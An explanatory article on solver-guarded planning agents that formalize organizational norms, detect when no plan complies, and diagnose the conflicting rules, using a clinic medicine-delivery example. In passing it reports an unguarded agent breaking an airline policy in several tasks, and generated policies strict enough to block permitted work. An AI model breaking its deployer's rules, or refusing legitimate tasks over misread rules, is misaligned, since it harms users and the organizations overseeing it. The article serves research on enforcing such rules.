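# What a solver-guarded planning agent does when no plan satisfies all its norms

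## What is solver-guarded planning, and when does no plan comply?

A planning agent is software that plans and carries out a sequence of actions to complete a task. In current agents, a language model usually does the planning, and the actions are tool calls, which are requests to other programs to do things like book a flight, refund a payment or send a file. People who deploy an agent usually have rules for how it should do its work. The easiest way to impose them is to include them in the model's instructions, which works most of the time but not always. In *Soteria*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a simulated airline's written policy with no other guard, and the model broke the policy 11 times over 50 customer-service tasks.

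Solver-guarded planning adds a check that does not depend on the language model's judgement. Each rule, or norm, becomes a logical formula, and the agent may carry out a plan only if a solver or a model checker has produced or accepted it. A solver is a program that searches for values that make a set of formulas true together, and a model checker searches the possible runs of a system for one that breaks a formula. In some systems, the language model only translates the task into a formal language and the solver computes the plan. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) calls this using the model as a formalizer. In other systems, such as Soteria, the language model writes the plan and a verifier accepts or rejects it.

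Either way, the guard can run into a situation in which there is nothing to accept.

### A clinic with four norms and three plans

Suppose a clinic uses such an agent to get medicine to a patient at home. The patient does not answer the phone, so nobody can obtain consent for anything. No one has approved any unusual expense. The clinic has given the agent four norms:

- N1: no record leaves the clinic without the patient's consent.
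- N2: the medicine arrives by 20:00.
- N3: the agent spends no more than 200 euros without approval.
- N4: the agent does not call off-duty staff.

Three plans are available, and there is no other.

| Plan | N1 (record) | N2 (20:00) | N3 (200 euros) | N4 (off-duty staff) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: an outside pharmacy delivers, and needs the record to do so | broken | kept | kept | kept |
| B: an off-duty nurse arranges a courier for 320 euros | kept | kept | broken | broken |
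| C: the agent waits until morning | kept | broken | kept | kept |

Each of the four norms is ordinary, and the agent could easily keep any one of them. A human reader can see the conflict at once from the table, but the agent starts with only a policy document, a list of tools and some facts.

### From a written rule to a formula

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies of guarded agents and found that most write their specifications in temporal logic, a logic for statements about sequences of states. A plan is a finite list of actions. Carrying it out from some starting state produces a trace, which is the list of states the world passes through, and the plan satisfies a formula if that trace does. A few operators go a long way:

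- **Always**, written G φ: φ is true in every state from now to the end of the trace.
- **Eventually**, written F φ: φ is true in at least one state from now on.
- **Until**, written φ U ψ: ψ becomes true at some point, and φ is true in every state before that point.
- **Weak until**, written φ W ψ: either φ U ψ, or φ stays true to the end and ψ never happens.

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, use them to formalize a company's travel manual. "Check the distance before any booking" becomes ¬(booked_train ∨ booked_flight) W checked_distance: no booking happens until a distance check does, and if no check ever happens, neither does a booking. The same notation serves for the clinic:

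- N1: ¬record_sent W consent
- N2: F (delivered ∧ time ≤ 20:00)
- N3: G (spent > 200 → approved)
- N4: G ¬off_duty_call

N3 contains a number, which plain temporal logic cannot handle, so MENTOR passes conditions on the details of a tool call to Z3. Z3 is a solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which extends logic with arithmetic, text strings and the like. Such tools routinely handle rules like N3. For example, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the documentation of a commercial product, includes a rule that a loan above 500,000 requires a co-signer.

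N2 requires an action, while N1, N3 and N4 only forbid things, and an agent can nearly always keep a set of prohibitions by doing nothing. Anand and colleagues noticed that an agent could comply perfectly with the prohibitions in their travel manual by checking the distance and then stopping, so they added an obligation, F (booking confirmed), to rule that out. In the clinic, the agent could keep all three prohibitions by waiting until morning, so only N2's deadline makes the set infeasible.

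The formulas have to be correct. In Soteria, a language model drafts them and people check the draft against the policy clause by clause. This took a few hours for each of three test domains and yielded 24, 33 and 41 formulas, but when He and colleagues audited the results, they still had to correct some and add others. MENTOR automates more of the job. One model translates the manual, another generates test traces and labels them compliant or not, and a third settles disagreements. Its designers acknowledge that agreement at the end of this loop is evidence of a faithful translation, not proof. Dantas and colleagues regard translation as the field's bottleneck. Their best-known figure, that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a standard planning language had the right meaning, comes from a 2024 benchmark and the models of that time.

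### The query and its three verdicts

With norms in hand, the guard has to connect them to what the agent can do. *MANTRA* (2026), an earlier paper by the MENTOR group, describes the usual construction. Fix a maximum number of steps, h. For each step i, add formulas under which a tool call at step i requires its preconditions to hold in state i and fixes its effects in state i+1. Then join these to the starting facts and the norms:

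Init(s₀) ∧ Trans(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Trans(sₕ₋₁, sₕ) ∧ N1 ∧ N2 ∧ N3 ∧ N4

If the solver returns *satisfiable*, it also returns values for all the variables, and those values define a compliant plan. *Unsatisfiable* means that no plan within h steps satisfies every norm. *Unknown* means that the solver did not determine whether such a plan exists.

The solver returns unsatisfiable for the clinic because each plan violates at least one norm. Consent never becomes true, so N1 becomes an unconditional ban on sending the record, which rules out Plan A. The courier costs 320 euros and nobody has approved it, so N3 rules out Plan B. N4 would rule it out anyway. Plan C delivers too late to satisfy N2.

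To check a single finished plan, the guard reverses the query. It fixes the actions and searches for a run of the plan that *breaks* a norm, so "satisfiable" now means that the solver has found a counterexample and the plan can break a norm. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) use this form of query in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* to test plans with a model checker.

A counterexample shows that one plan violates a norm, but a compliant plan may still exist. Soteria sends the verifier's diagnosis back to the language model and allows eight retries, but eight failures don't prove that no plan complies either. With one of the smaller models, only 38 of 60 planning attempts on the airline tasks produced a verified plan. When He and colleagues supplied a library of verified sub-plans, the count rose to 65 of 68, and the few remaining failures were mostly syntax errors. The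 norms could therefore be satisfied in nearly all cases, and the earlier failures came mainly from the model writing bad plans.

An "unknown" result needs similar care. It can mean that an automated prover did not finish, which He and colleagues concede may happen with theirs. Ramani and colleagues use the word for a generated model that the checker could not parse, which happened in 6.87% of cases with GPT-5 and in 34.61% with the older GPT-4o. An agent that took either result to mean that no plan complies would be acting on a conflict that nobody had established.

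Once a plan passes the check, the agent executes it. In Soteria, a monitor checks each tool call against the formulas again during execution, because the language model may deviate from its own plan. Soteria also relies on this monitor when it has to fall back on a plan that passed only some of the checks. MENTOR tests each call and treats it as safe only if the agent could still finish the job compliantly afterwards. In the clinic, no call would pass that test, even at the first step.

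### Hard and soft constraints

The discussion so far has treated the norms as hard constraints, formulas that every accepted plan must satisfy. Huang and colleagues define constraints this way too, counting a sentence as a constraint when a plan is valid if and only if it meets each of the sentence's conditions. A single constraint can rule out every plan. In one of their examples, a red block sits on a blue one, and the task is to reverse them. If an added sentence says that no stack may ever be more than one block high, no plan exists. Language models do not reliably notice when this happens. Huang and colleagues list "hallucinating plans that do not exist" among the errors of models that planned without a solver.

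A soft constraint is a formula that a plan may violate for a stated penalty. If the clinic declared N2 soft, Plan C would become acceptable, with a penalty for lateness. Relaxation here means accepting a plan that breaks a norm because no plan satisfies them all, and it applies only to norms. The query also contains formulas that state facts, such as the courier's fee and the patient's silence, and softening those would only give the solver a false description of the world.

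The problem rarely arises in many published test domains, because denying a request counts as a compliant outcome. Soteria's cancellation plan, for example, can end with the reservation cancelled or with the request denied and the reservation unchanged, and both outcomes satisfy the airline's policy. In the clinic case, refusing the job is not compliant, because the medicine would not arrive by 20:00.

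### Conflicts of logic, of physics and of circumstance

Sets of norms can be infeasible for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot with a set of values Ω, an action theory γ that lists what each action changes and when, and a starting state s₀. It calls the triple (Ω, γ, s₀) a *moral conflict* if no plan of any length satisfies every formula in Ω. An infeasible norm set is a moral conflict in this sense even if its norms have little to do with morality, since the paper counts "do not leave doors open" as a value alongside "do not harm humans".

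A conflict is *physical* if it persists from every starting state with the action theory held fixed, and *logical* if it persists under every starting state and every action theory.

Norms can conflict logically or physically. "The door is always shut" and "the door is open at some point" conflict logically, because they contradict each other whatever the robot can do. "The door is open at some point" and "the door is shut when the plan ends" conflict physically for a robot that can open doors but not close them. Whether the door starts open or shut, that robot will violate one of the two norms. A robot that could also close doors could satisfy both.

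The clinic's norms clash only because of this evening's facts, so the conflict is of neither kind. Plan A would comply if the patient answered the phone and consented, and Plan B would comply if the courier charged 180 euros and the nurse were on duty. Grandi and colleagues give a similar example, in which people block the way of a robot carrying blood through a hospital. The robot can ask them to move, which delays the delivery, or sound a horn, which annoys them, but its formulas call for a delivery with neither delay nor annoyance. In an empty corridor, it would satisfy all its formulas by driving on.

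A logical conflict can be found from the formulas alone, before anyone deploys the agent, and is fixed by rewriting the rules. Amazon's commercial checker, which tests claims in text rather than plans, returns a similar verdict, "impossible", when contradictions in the premises or the policy rules leave no valid conclusion to draw (AWS, *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningFinding*). A physical conflict can be found by comparing the rules with the list of tools. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a company preprint, reports a closely related case. A language model had turned the clause "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it. No conversation that began with an unknown user could proceed, and a simple comparison of rules with tools was enough to catch the mistake. Neither check reveals a conflict of circumstance,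 and the clinic could have reviewed its four norms repeatedly without finding a problem.

So the agent has to discover conflicts while planning. Grandi and colleagues prove that deciding whether a moral problem is a conflict is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as classical planning. No known algorithm solves all such problems in a time that grows only polynomially with their size. Their definition of a conflict also covers plans of every length, whereas an unsatisfiable result at h steps doesn't rule out a compliant plan with more steps. This gap does not arise in the clinic example, where the list of plans is complete, but it may when an agent has forty tools and a long task.

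### The possible responses

An agent that has established that no plan complies has several options. It can relax norms by weight, assigning a number to each norm and choosing the plan whose broken norms have the lowest total. It can relax them by rank, using a strict priority ordering in which no gain on a lower norm makes up for a loss on a higher one. It can use minimum-violation planning, which accounts for how far or for how long a plan breaks each norm and searches for the plan that does so least. It can refuse, either by stopping or by declining the task. It can also escalate by leaving the choice between Plans A, B and C to a person.

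## How does the planner find out which norms clash?

An "unsatisfiable" result for the clinic means that the starting facts, tool effects and norms can't all hold at once, but it doesn't show which norms clash. To find that out, the planner has to label the norms before it runs the query.

### Labels and cores

SMT-LIB (2026), the standard input language for SMT solvers, lets a program name any formula it asserts. If the solver finds the formulas unsatisfiable, the program can request an *unsatisfiable core*, a list of names whose formulas have no solution when combined with all the unnamed ones.

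A common way to implement this is to give each named norm N a switch, which is a new true-or-false variable ℓ. The solver receives the formula ℓ → N instead of N itself, then searches for a solution in which every switch is on. If it derives a contradiction, the switches used in the derivation make up the core. In Z3, the command assert_and_track adds a formula together with its switch (Bjørner, 2025, *Programming Z3*).

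Unnamed formulas never appear in a core, so a planner can name the four norms and leave the courier's fee and the workings of the tools unnamed. A core then contains only norms, which somebody could decide to relax. This works only if the unnamed formulas can be satisfied on their own. If the staff database lists the nurse as both on duty and off duty, the query is unsatisfiable whatever the norms are, and the solver may return an empty core. It is therefore worth running the query once without the norms to check for this.

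### Why a core can be too large

A core only has to be unsatisfiable, so it may contain norms that aren't needed for the conflict. According to *SMT Solver Outputs*, part of the documentation for cvc5, another widely used solver, solvers generally try to make cores small, but only as far as they can without running more queries. Z3 does not minimise cores by default, and according to a note in its documentation, minimising them takes more computation. For the clinic, {N1, N2, N3, N4} is a correct core. If the clinic had a fifth norm about keeping a log, a core that included it could also be correct.

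Deletion testing shrinks a core. The planner removes one norm and runs the query again. If the remaining norms are still unsatisfiable, the conflict exists without that norm, so the planner leaves it out for good. If the query returns a compliant plan, the planner puts the norm back.

| Norm removed | Norms left | Plan that keeps them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | N2, N3, N4 | A | N1 goes back |
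| N2 | N1, N3, N4 | C | N2 goes back |
| N3 | N1, N2, N4 | none | N3 stays out |
| N4 | N1, N2 | B | N4 goes back |

The planner ends up with {N1, N2, N4}. If it had tested N4 before N3, it would have ended up with {N1, N2, N3}. Both answers are correct, and which one the planner finds depends only on the order of testing.

Deletion testing takes one query per norm, and each query can be as hard as the original planning problem. Bjørner also gives code for QuickXplain, which splits the set of norms in half and can discard many at once. It saves the most queries when only a few norms in a long list conflict.

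Cores are also useful as feedback to a language model. In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026), language models answered groups of related questions about a single case file, and a solver checked whether all the answers could be true together. If they could not, a core identified the clashing answers and the model revised them. Deletion testing was used when the solver could not supply a core. The share of groups with consistent answers rose from 0.56 to 0.94. Most of the gain came from checking alone, which typically added 0.30 to 0.35, while repair added another 0.05 to 0.10. The models were free to withdraw their own answers, but a planning agent did not write the clinic's norms and has no obvious right to withdraw one just because it appears in a core.

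### Minimal unsatisfiable subsets and minimal correction sets

A set that survives deletion testing is a *minimal unsatisfiable subset*. Its norms cannot all be satisfied, but removing any one of them makes the rest satisfiable. The clinic has two such subsets, {N1, N2, N3} and {N1, N2, N4}.

Each set explains why no plan complies, but neither is enough to show how to get one that does. Suppose the solver reports only {N1, N2, N3}. The natural response is to ask the manager to approve the 320 euros, which resolves N3. The planner then runs the query again and still finds no compliant plan, because the courier plan also requires calling an off-duty nurse. That call violates N4, which nobody asked about because it wasn't in the report.

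A *minimal correction set* is a set of norms whose removal makes the rest satisfiable, and which contains no smaller set that would do the same. The clinic has three: {N1}, {N2} and {N3, N4}. {N3, N4} is minimal even though it has more members than the other two, because dropping only N3 or only N4 leaves the remaining norms unsatisfiable.

In the clinic, each correction set is the set of norms that one plan breaks: N1 for Plan A, N3 and N4 for Plan B, and N2 for Plan C. But the norms a plan breaks don't always form a correction set. A plan that sent the record to the outside pharmacy and also called an off-duty nurse would break N1 and N4, and {N1, N4} is not minimal, because Plan A breaks only N1.

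### How each family determines the other

A *hitting set* of a family of sets contains at least one member of each set. The minimal correction sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal unsatisfiable subsets, and vice versa. Bjørner credits this duality to Raymond Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosis.

Every correction set must include at least one norm from every minimal unsatisfiable subset. If the planner removes some norms but leaves one of these subsets untouched, the remaining norms still contain that subset, so no plan satisfies them. Removing one norm from each subset is also enough. Any unsatisfiable set of norms contains a minimal unsatisfiable subset, and none is left intact, so some plan satisfies the remaining norms.

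For the reverse direction, take any unsatisfiable set U and any correction set C. If they had no norm in common, U would lie entirely within the norms that remain after removing C. Those norms are satisfiable, so U would be too, which is a contradiction. U must therefore share a norm with every correction set. Conversely, suppose a set S shares a norm with every minimal correction set. If a plan kept every norm in S, it would break only norms outside S, and those broken norms would contain a minimal correction set that shares no norm with S. This contradicts the assumption, so S is unsatisfiable.

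In the clinic, a set that hits {N1}, {N2} and {N3, N4} has to contain N1, N2 and at least one of N3 and N4. The smallest such sets are {N1, N2, N3} and {N1, N2, N4}. Either N1 or N2 alone hits both of those sets. A set that contains neither N1 nor N2 needs both N3 and N4 to hit them.

### The cost of finding them all

A planner that offers every way to resolve a clash needs every correction set, and there may be a great many. No minimal unsatisfiable subset can contain another, so 24 norms can have at most about 2.7 million such subsets, and 41 norms about 269 billion. (Soteria's smallest and largest test policies had 24 and 41 formulas.) An ordinary company policy probably has far fewer, but nobody can know that before searching for them.

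*Algorithms for Computing Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets of Constraints* (Liffiton and Sakallah, 2008) gives an algorithm that finds all the minimal unsatisfiable subsets of a problem. It first collects every correction set, then uses the duality to compute the unsatisfiable subsets as hitting sets of those correction sets. On hard problems, the first stage often never finishes, and an interrupted run may have produced no unsatisfiable subset.

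*Fast, Flexible MUS Enumeration* (Liffiton, Previti and colleagues, 2015) therefore argues for partial enumeration, in which results arrive one at a time and the user can stop at any point. Bjørner's code for a method of this kind, called MARCO, keeps a map of the subsets of norms that it has not yet ruled in or out and repeats the following steps:

1. Pick an unexplored subset and run the query on it.
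2. If no plan satisfies it, shrink it to a minimal unsatisfiable subset and cross off every set that contains the result.
3. If some plan does, add norms until no more will fit. The norms left outside form a minimal correction set. Cross off every subset of the enlarged set.

The clinic example takes five rounds, two for the unsatisfiable subsets and three for the correction sets. After one round, the planner might have found only the conflict {N1, N2, N3}, so an agent with little time should treat its list of conflicts as incomplete unless the map is empty. Solvers that search for the lowest-penalty relaxation also use cores internally, and they can often find it without listing every conflict.

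### What an "unsatisfiable" verdict does not prove

The query covers only plans of up to h steps, and only the tools that somebody put into the model.

Suppose Plan B takes six tool calls, Plans A and C take three each, and the planner has set the step limit h to four. The clinic's norms do clash, so the solver's verdict of "unsatisfiable" is correct, but the limit excludes Plan B from the query and so distorts the diagnosis. Given just Plans A and C, the only minimal unsatisfiable subset is {N1, N2}, and the correction sets are {N1} and {N2}. The clinic would conclude that it had to choose between the patient's privacy and the patient's deadline, when it could have avoided both losses by spending 320 euros and making a phone call.

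A gap in the world model can do the same, and raising the step limit will not fix it. If the tool list omits the call to off-duty staff, the solver returns {N1, N2} at every h. A gap can also create a conflict where none exists. If the clinic had its own driver on duty and the model left him out, the solver would find no compliant plan even though one existed.

Such gaps are a realistic worry when a language model writes the model of the world. Huang and colleagues tested four reasoning models as planners and as formalizers, and adding a one-sentence constraint to a task roughly halved their performance. A wrongly formalized norm can produce a false conflict too.

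Correction sets are more reliable than unsatisfiable subsets when h increases. To show that {N1} is a correction set, the solver has to find a plan that keeps the other three norms, and that plan still exists at a larger h. The set may stop being minimal if a longer plan breaks no norms. A subset is unsatisfiable only if no plan keeps all its norms, so a single longer plan that does can refute it.

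If a query times out with "unknown" during deletion testing, the planner can't tell whether the remaining norms clash, but it can safely put the removed norm back. The set is still unsatisfiable, though it may not end up minimal.

### Proving that no plan of any length complies

Sometimes the norms limit how long a useful plan can be. If it is 17:00 and each action takes at least five minutes, the agent can complete at most 36 actions, one after another, before the clinic's deadline at 20:00. A query with h set to 36 then covers every plan that could satisfy N2, so "unsatisfiable" means that no plan of any length satisfies all the norms in the query under that model of the world.

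Without a deadline, the planner can search every reachable state. A shortest compliant plan never returns to the same state with the same progress on its norms, so in a finite model the search eventually runs out of new states. If it ends without finding a compliant plan, none exists. But the number of states can be very large. Thirty yes-or-no facts allow more than a billion combinations, before counting progress on the norms.

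Some planners can also produce an unsolvability certificate, a proof that a separate program can check. Eifler, Frank and Hoffmann, in *Explaining Soft-Goal Conflicts through Constraint Relaxations* (2022), note that such certificates are not meant for human readers and do not show how to make a task solvable. They contrast the certificates with "excuses", an earlier kind of explanation that lists changes to the starting facts, or extra objects, that would make a plan possible. An excuse for the clinic might be "the patient has consented". If the patient did consent but nobody recorded it, the excuse reveals an error in the model.

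### The smallest change that removes a conflict

Eifler and colleagues also search the whole state space, but they do it to find how far a resource limit or a time window would have to move for a conflict to disappear. Their tasks have soft goals, which a plan may leave unachieved. A conflict is a minimal set of goals that no plan can achieve together, which makes it a minimal unsatisfiable subset with goals in place of norms. They use "relaxation" to mean loosening a limit, such as a battery level or a closing time, so that every old plan remains valid and new ones may appear. They explain a conflict by giving all the minimal relaxations that remove it.

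In the paper's main example, a rover can upload data only between times 4 and 6, and it cannot deliver two particular samples. The explanation is that delivering them would require the window to open three time units earlier or close one unit later. For the clinic, raising the spending limit from 200 to 320 euros would remove the conflict {N1, N2, N3} but leave {N1, N2, N4} in place. If Plan C delivered at 08:00, moving the deadline by twelve hours would remove both conflicts.

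The obvious method is to solve the task afresh at every setting of the limit. Eifler and colleagues propose two improvements:

- **Internal Constraint Reuse (ICR)** carries forward the sets of goals that the search has already achieved under tighter limits. Those sets remain achievable under looser ones, so the search can skip states that could not add to them.
- **Search Space Reuse (SSR)** stores the states that a tight limit put out of reach and resumes from them when the limit loosens, instead of starting again.

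They prove that on some families of tasks both algorithms generate exponentially fewer states than the baseline. They then ran all three methods on seven planning domains, allowing two hours and 4 GB of memory per instance. An instance counted as solved only if the method had found every conflict at every setting of the limit. Added up by type of domain, the results were:

| Domains | Instances | Baseline | ICR | SSR |
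|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four with limited resources | 160 | 61 | 81 | 52 |
| Three with time windows | 408 | 205 | 220 | 293 |

ICR did better with resources and SSR with time windows. Eifler and colleagues explain that slightly widening a window usually adds only a few new moments at which an action can start, so SSR has little more to search. Increasing a resource permits new actions in many new orders, so ICR's stronger pruning matters more.

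Even the better algorithm for each type failed on about half of the resource instances and more than a quarter of the time-window instances, most often because it ran out of time. Each instance had at most five plan properties in addition to its original goals, and only one limit varied. An agent with dozens of norms and an hour until its deadline would have to compute less, for example only how far one deadline must move to remove one conflict.

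## Is the conflict real, or an error in the formalized norms?

The solver works on formulas, but the clinic wrote its norms as sentences. If a formula is stricter than its sentence, or the sentence is stricter than what the clinic meant, the solver can report a conflict that a sensible employee would never have run into.

### How a reasonable rule becomes an impossible one

Suppose N1 comes from a longer sentence in the clinic's privacy policy. No record leaves the clinic without the patient's consent, except that staff may send it to whoever provides the care if the patient needs urgent treatment and does not respond. The language model that drafted the formulas dropped the exception. A doctor has marked tonight's dose as urgent, so restoring the exception changes the outcome:

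N1′: ¬record_sent W (consent ∨ emergency)

Plan A now satisfies every norm. Both of the clinic's minimal unsatisfiable subsets contained N1, so this one edit removes both conflicts.

A translation can also make a condition too broad. If the clinic's rule was "do not call off-duty staff about routine matters", N4 omits the last three words and bans a call that the rule allows. Another example is the NOMOS rule that blocked the authentication tools until authentication had taken place. A translation can also turn a default into an absolute rule. People write "normally" or "as a rule" to leave room for exceptions they haven't thought of, but a formula that begins with G leaves no room for them.

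Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a system in which a language model writes a new policy for each task before seeing any of the user's data. Some of its policies were too strict. One could match only "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had "London Luxury". Another rejected a change to a rent "standing order" because the database stored it as a one-time payment. Depending on the model, agents under these policies completed one to five fewer of 97 short tasks than agents with no policy. The difference is small, but an agent blocked by an overly strict rule has no direct way to tell it from a real prohibition.

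Even a perfect translation fails if the sentence itself is wrong. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, distinguish the specified policy, which is what the organisation wrote down, from the required policy, which is what it actually wants. They looked for gaps between the two in customer-service tasks for a simulated airline and a simulated shop:

- The shop's policy allows exchanges only for a different version of the same product. A customer with a broken chair wants the same chair again, and the policy has no exception for defects.
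- The airline's policy offers compensation to customers who complain about a delay and want to change or cancel. The airline meant to compensate eligible customers whether or not they wanted a change.
- Travel insurance covers cancellation for "health or weather reasons". The airline meant these as examples, but an agent reads them as a complete list.

On airline tasks built around such gaps, Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 1% of the time, compared with 66% on the ordinary tasks. It mostly failed by following the written policy.

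### Norms that give way to exceptions

One remedy is to use a logic with built-in exceptions. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) uses defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligations and permissions with three kinds of rules. Strict rules have no exceptions, defeasible rules apply unless there is evidence to the contrary, and defeaters can only block another rule's conclusion. A superiority relation determines which of two conflicting rules takes precedence.

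The clinic could write its privacy policy as two rules:

- r1 (defeasible): without consent, the agent must not send the record.
- r2 (defeater): in an emergency, that prohibition does not follow.

Tonight both conditions are true, so r2 blocks r1 and the agent may send the record, but it doesn't have to. To make sending mandatory, the clinic would replace r2 with a defeasible rule that requires sending the record, and rank that rule above r1. If r1 were strict, r2 would have no effect.

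To prove an obligation, the theorem prover finds a rule that supports it, collects the applicable rules against it, and checks that a stronger rule overrides each of those. The clinic can therefore add an exception without changing r1, whereas adding one to N1 meant rewriting the formula.

Someone still has to decide which norm takes priority. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026) work this out in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* for an agent that learns a person's privacy norms from conversation. They sort conflicts by how the behaviours that the norms cover overlap. In a *direct* conflict, two norms cover the same behaviour. In an *indirect* conflict, one behaviour is a special case of the other. In an *intersecting* conflict, the behaviours overlap only partly.

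For private information, their agent treats anything without a permission as forbidden. A later prohibition cancels a permission if it covers all the behaviour the permission allows. A prohibition that covers only part of that behaviour overrides the permission for that part, whichever came first.

Under these rules, the clinic's emergency exception survives if the clinic stated it after N1. But if the clinic reissued the general ban next year and forgot to repeat the exception, the exception would lapse. The clinic might not expect this if it only meant to tidy up its handbook. Olson and colleagues intend the rules to work this way. In one of their examples, a woman tells the agent to share her health conditions with her children and later tells it not to share her medical records, and the later ban covers the children too.

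The rules of the agent SocialBot provably never both permit and forbid the same behaviour in the same context. SocialBot answered all 1,536 synthetic test dialogues correctly, but the test was narrow, since the only action was sharing somebody's preferences. The system also reduces "you must share this" to "you may share this", so SocialBot can always comply by declining to answer and never faces a set of norms it cannot satisfy.

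### Norms for when another norm is broken

An exception makes an action compliant, whereas a *contrary-to-duty* norm specifies what to do after a violation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* (2022) gives the example of a fine for overdue books. For the clinic, such a norm might be N5: if the medicine is late, phone the patient.

These norms are notoriously hard to formalize. The standard illustration is a puzzle that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. It has four sentences, shown here in the symbols of standard deontic logic, where O means "it ought to be that":

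| Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|
| 1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. | O g |
| 2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. | O(g → t) |
| 3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. | ¬g → O ¬t |
| 4. He does not go. | ¬g |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* calls this the most natural way to symbolize them. Sentences 1 and 2 imply that Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming (O t), while sentences 3 and 4 imply that he ought not to (O ¬t). Standard deontic logic doesn't allow contradictory obligations, so the four sentences are inconsistent once formalized, though they seem consistent in English.

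Changing the formulas causes another problem, because an instruction that is separate in English becomes redundant in the logic. If sentence 2 becomes g → O t, it follows from sentence 4, since a conditional with a false first half counts as true. If sentence 3 becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from sentence 1.

Saint Croix and Thomason (2014), in *Chisholm's Paradox and Conditional Oughts*, argue that no definitive solution to Chisholm's paradox has emerged because it contains several distinct problems. Mott (1973), in *On Chisholm's paradox*, concluded that what we ought to do depends on the best world we can reach from here, not on a perfect world, which is a lesson well suited to a planner.

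A planner that only tests plans against formulas avoids the contradiction. Suppose g means that Jones visits and t means that he announces the visit. If the norms are g, g → t and ¬g → ¬t, and ¬g is a fact, the only minimal unsatisfiable subset is {g}. Once the planner drops g, the solver returns the sensible plan, in which Jones stays at home and doesn't announce a visit.

The paradox can return during drafting, though. Suppose a language model reads sentences 1 and 2, infers that Jones must tell his neighbours, and adds t as a separate norm. Then t clashes with ¬g → ¬t, and the solver reports a second conflict that only the drafting created. One way to resolve it is to violate sentence 3, so that Jones announces a visit he will not make.

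### Why a hard constraint disables the fallback

The clinic can write N5 as G((time > 20:00 ∧ ¬delivered) → F phoned). If N2, the deadline, is a hard constraint, the medicine arrives by 20:00 in every plan the solver accepts, so the "if" part of N5 is never true and N5 changes nothing. When no plan can meet the deadline, which is the case N5 was written for, the solver accepts no plan and nobody phones the patient.

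It takes effect only if the planner is allowed to break N2. Once N2 is out of the query and N5 is still in it, Plan C passes only if the agent adds a phone call after 20:00. (The patient may still not answer, but N5 requires only the call.)

The clinic could instead combine the two into one hard norm to deliver by 20:00 or phone the patient. A late delivery with a phone call would then be fully compliant, and the agent could choose it even when a cheap courier was available. Keeping N2 soft and N5 hard preserves the difference between delivering on time and making up for failing to do so. Neufeld and colleagues make a related criticism of linear temporal logic, which they say cannot properly express an obligation to compensate for a violation. They chose defeasible deontic logic partly for this reason.

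### A supervisor that picks the lesser evil

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues introduced their normative supervisor in 2021, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They attached it to an agent that had learned to play Pac-Man by reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The game awards 200 points for eating a "scared" ghost, but the supervisor's norm forbids eating ghosts. Before each move, the supervisor translates the positions on the board into facts, and a theorem prover derives which of the five possible moves the norm forbids. The agent then makes the remaining move it has learned to value most.

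Sometimes a scared ghost approaches Pac-Man from each side and no move complies with the norms. The supervisor then scores each move by assuming it is obligatory and subtracting the number of rules the prover defeats from the number it applies. The move with the highest score wins. Every norm counts equally, regardless of its importance. If moves tie, as when eating either ghost is equally forbidden, the learned policy chooses between them by expected game score, because it was trained only on game points.

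The supervisor also saves a report on each violation. In a version of the game that protected only the blue ghost, the reports showed four places in the maze where Pac-Man might be unable to comply. They also showed that the norm was too loose. Pac-Man sometimes ate a ghost in the same move as a power pellet, which makes ghosts scared. The norm covered only ghosts that were already scared, so the prover classed the move as compliant. A search for infeasible norm sets would miss this kind of error because the norms don't conflict.

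Neufeld and colleagues then added a norm telling Pac-Man to avoid those four places. The number of blue ghosts he ate fell from 0.01 per game to zero, and his win rate fell from 94% to 87%. Each test had only 100 games, so 0.01 per game is about one ghost in total. In the 2022 paper's run of 1,000 games with both ghosts protected, the agent still ate each ghost about 0.02 times per game, compared with 0.87 times for the same learned policy without the supervisor.

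This repair made the norms stricter and prevented the conflict at an earlier stage. The clinic could similarly ask every patient for emergency consent at registration.

Later versions moved the norms into training. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) used the supervisor's conclusions to decide when to punish a learning agent. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) trained agents to minimise penalties for violations, and reports that this captured contrary-to-duty obligations and exceptions in its case studies. An agent can still break a norm that carries a penalty, and a fallback norm can then apply.

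### Systems that repair their own formulas

*MANTRA* automates the search for translation errors, though it builds tests for agents and does not guard live plans. Language models separately produce a set of checks and a model of the permitted procedure from the same part of a manual, and Z3 searches for disagreements between them. It first searches for runs that pass every check but violate a precondition in the procedure model. Such a run suggests that a check is missing or the procedure model is too strict. It then searches for runs that the procedure model allows but that fail exactly one check, which suggests that the check is too strict.

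A language model acting as judge decides what to change. It can add a precondition, edit a check or delete one. After up to five rounds, unresolved cases go to a person. Later automatic edits cannot overwrite that person's repair without human approval.

The published run used GPT-5.4 and plans of up to 16 steps. Of 703 generated test cases, 285 (about 41%) made it into the final set. People inspected every case that passed automatically and removed a few, but they didn't review the unresolved ones, so the run provides no evidence about how well the human fallback works. The inspection found no case in which the checks and the procedure model shared a mistake.

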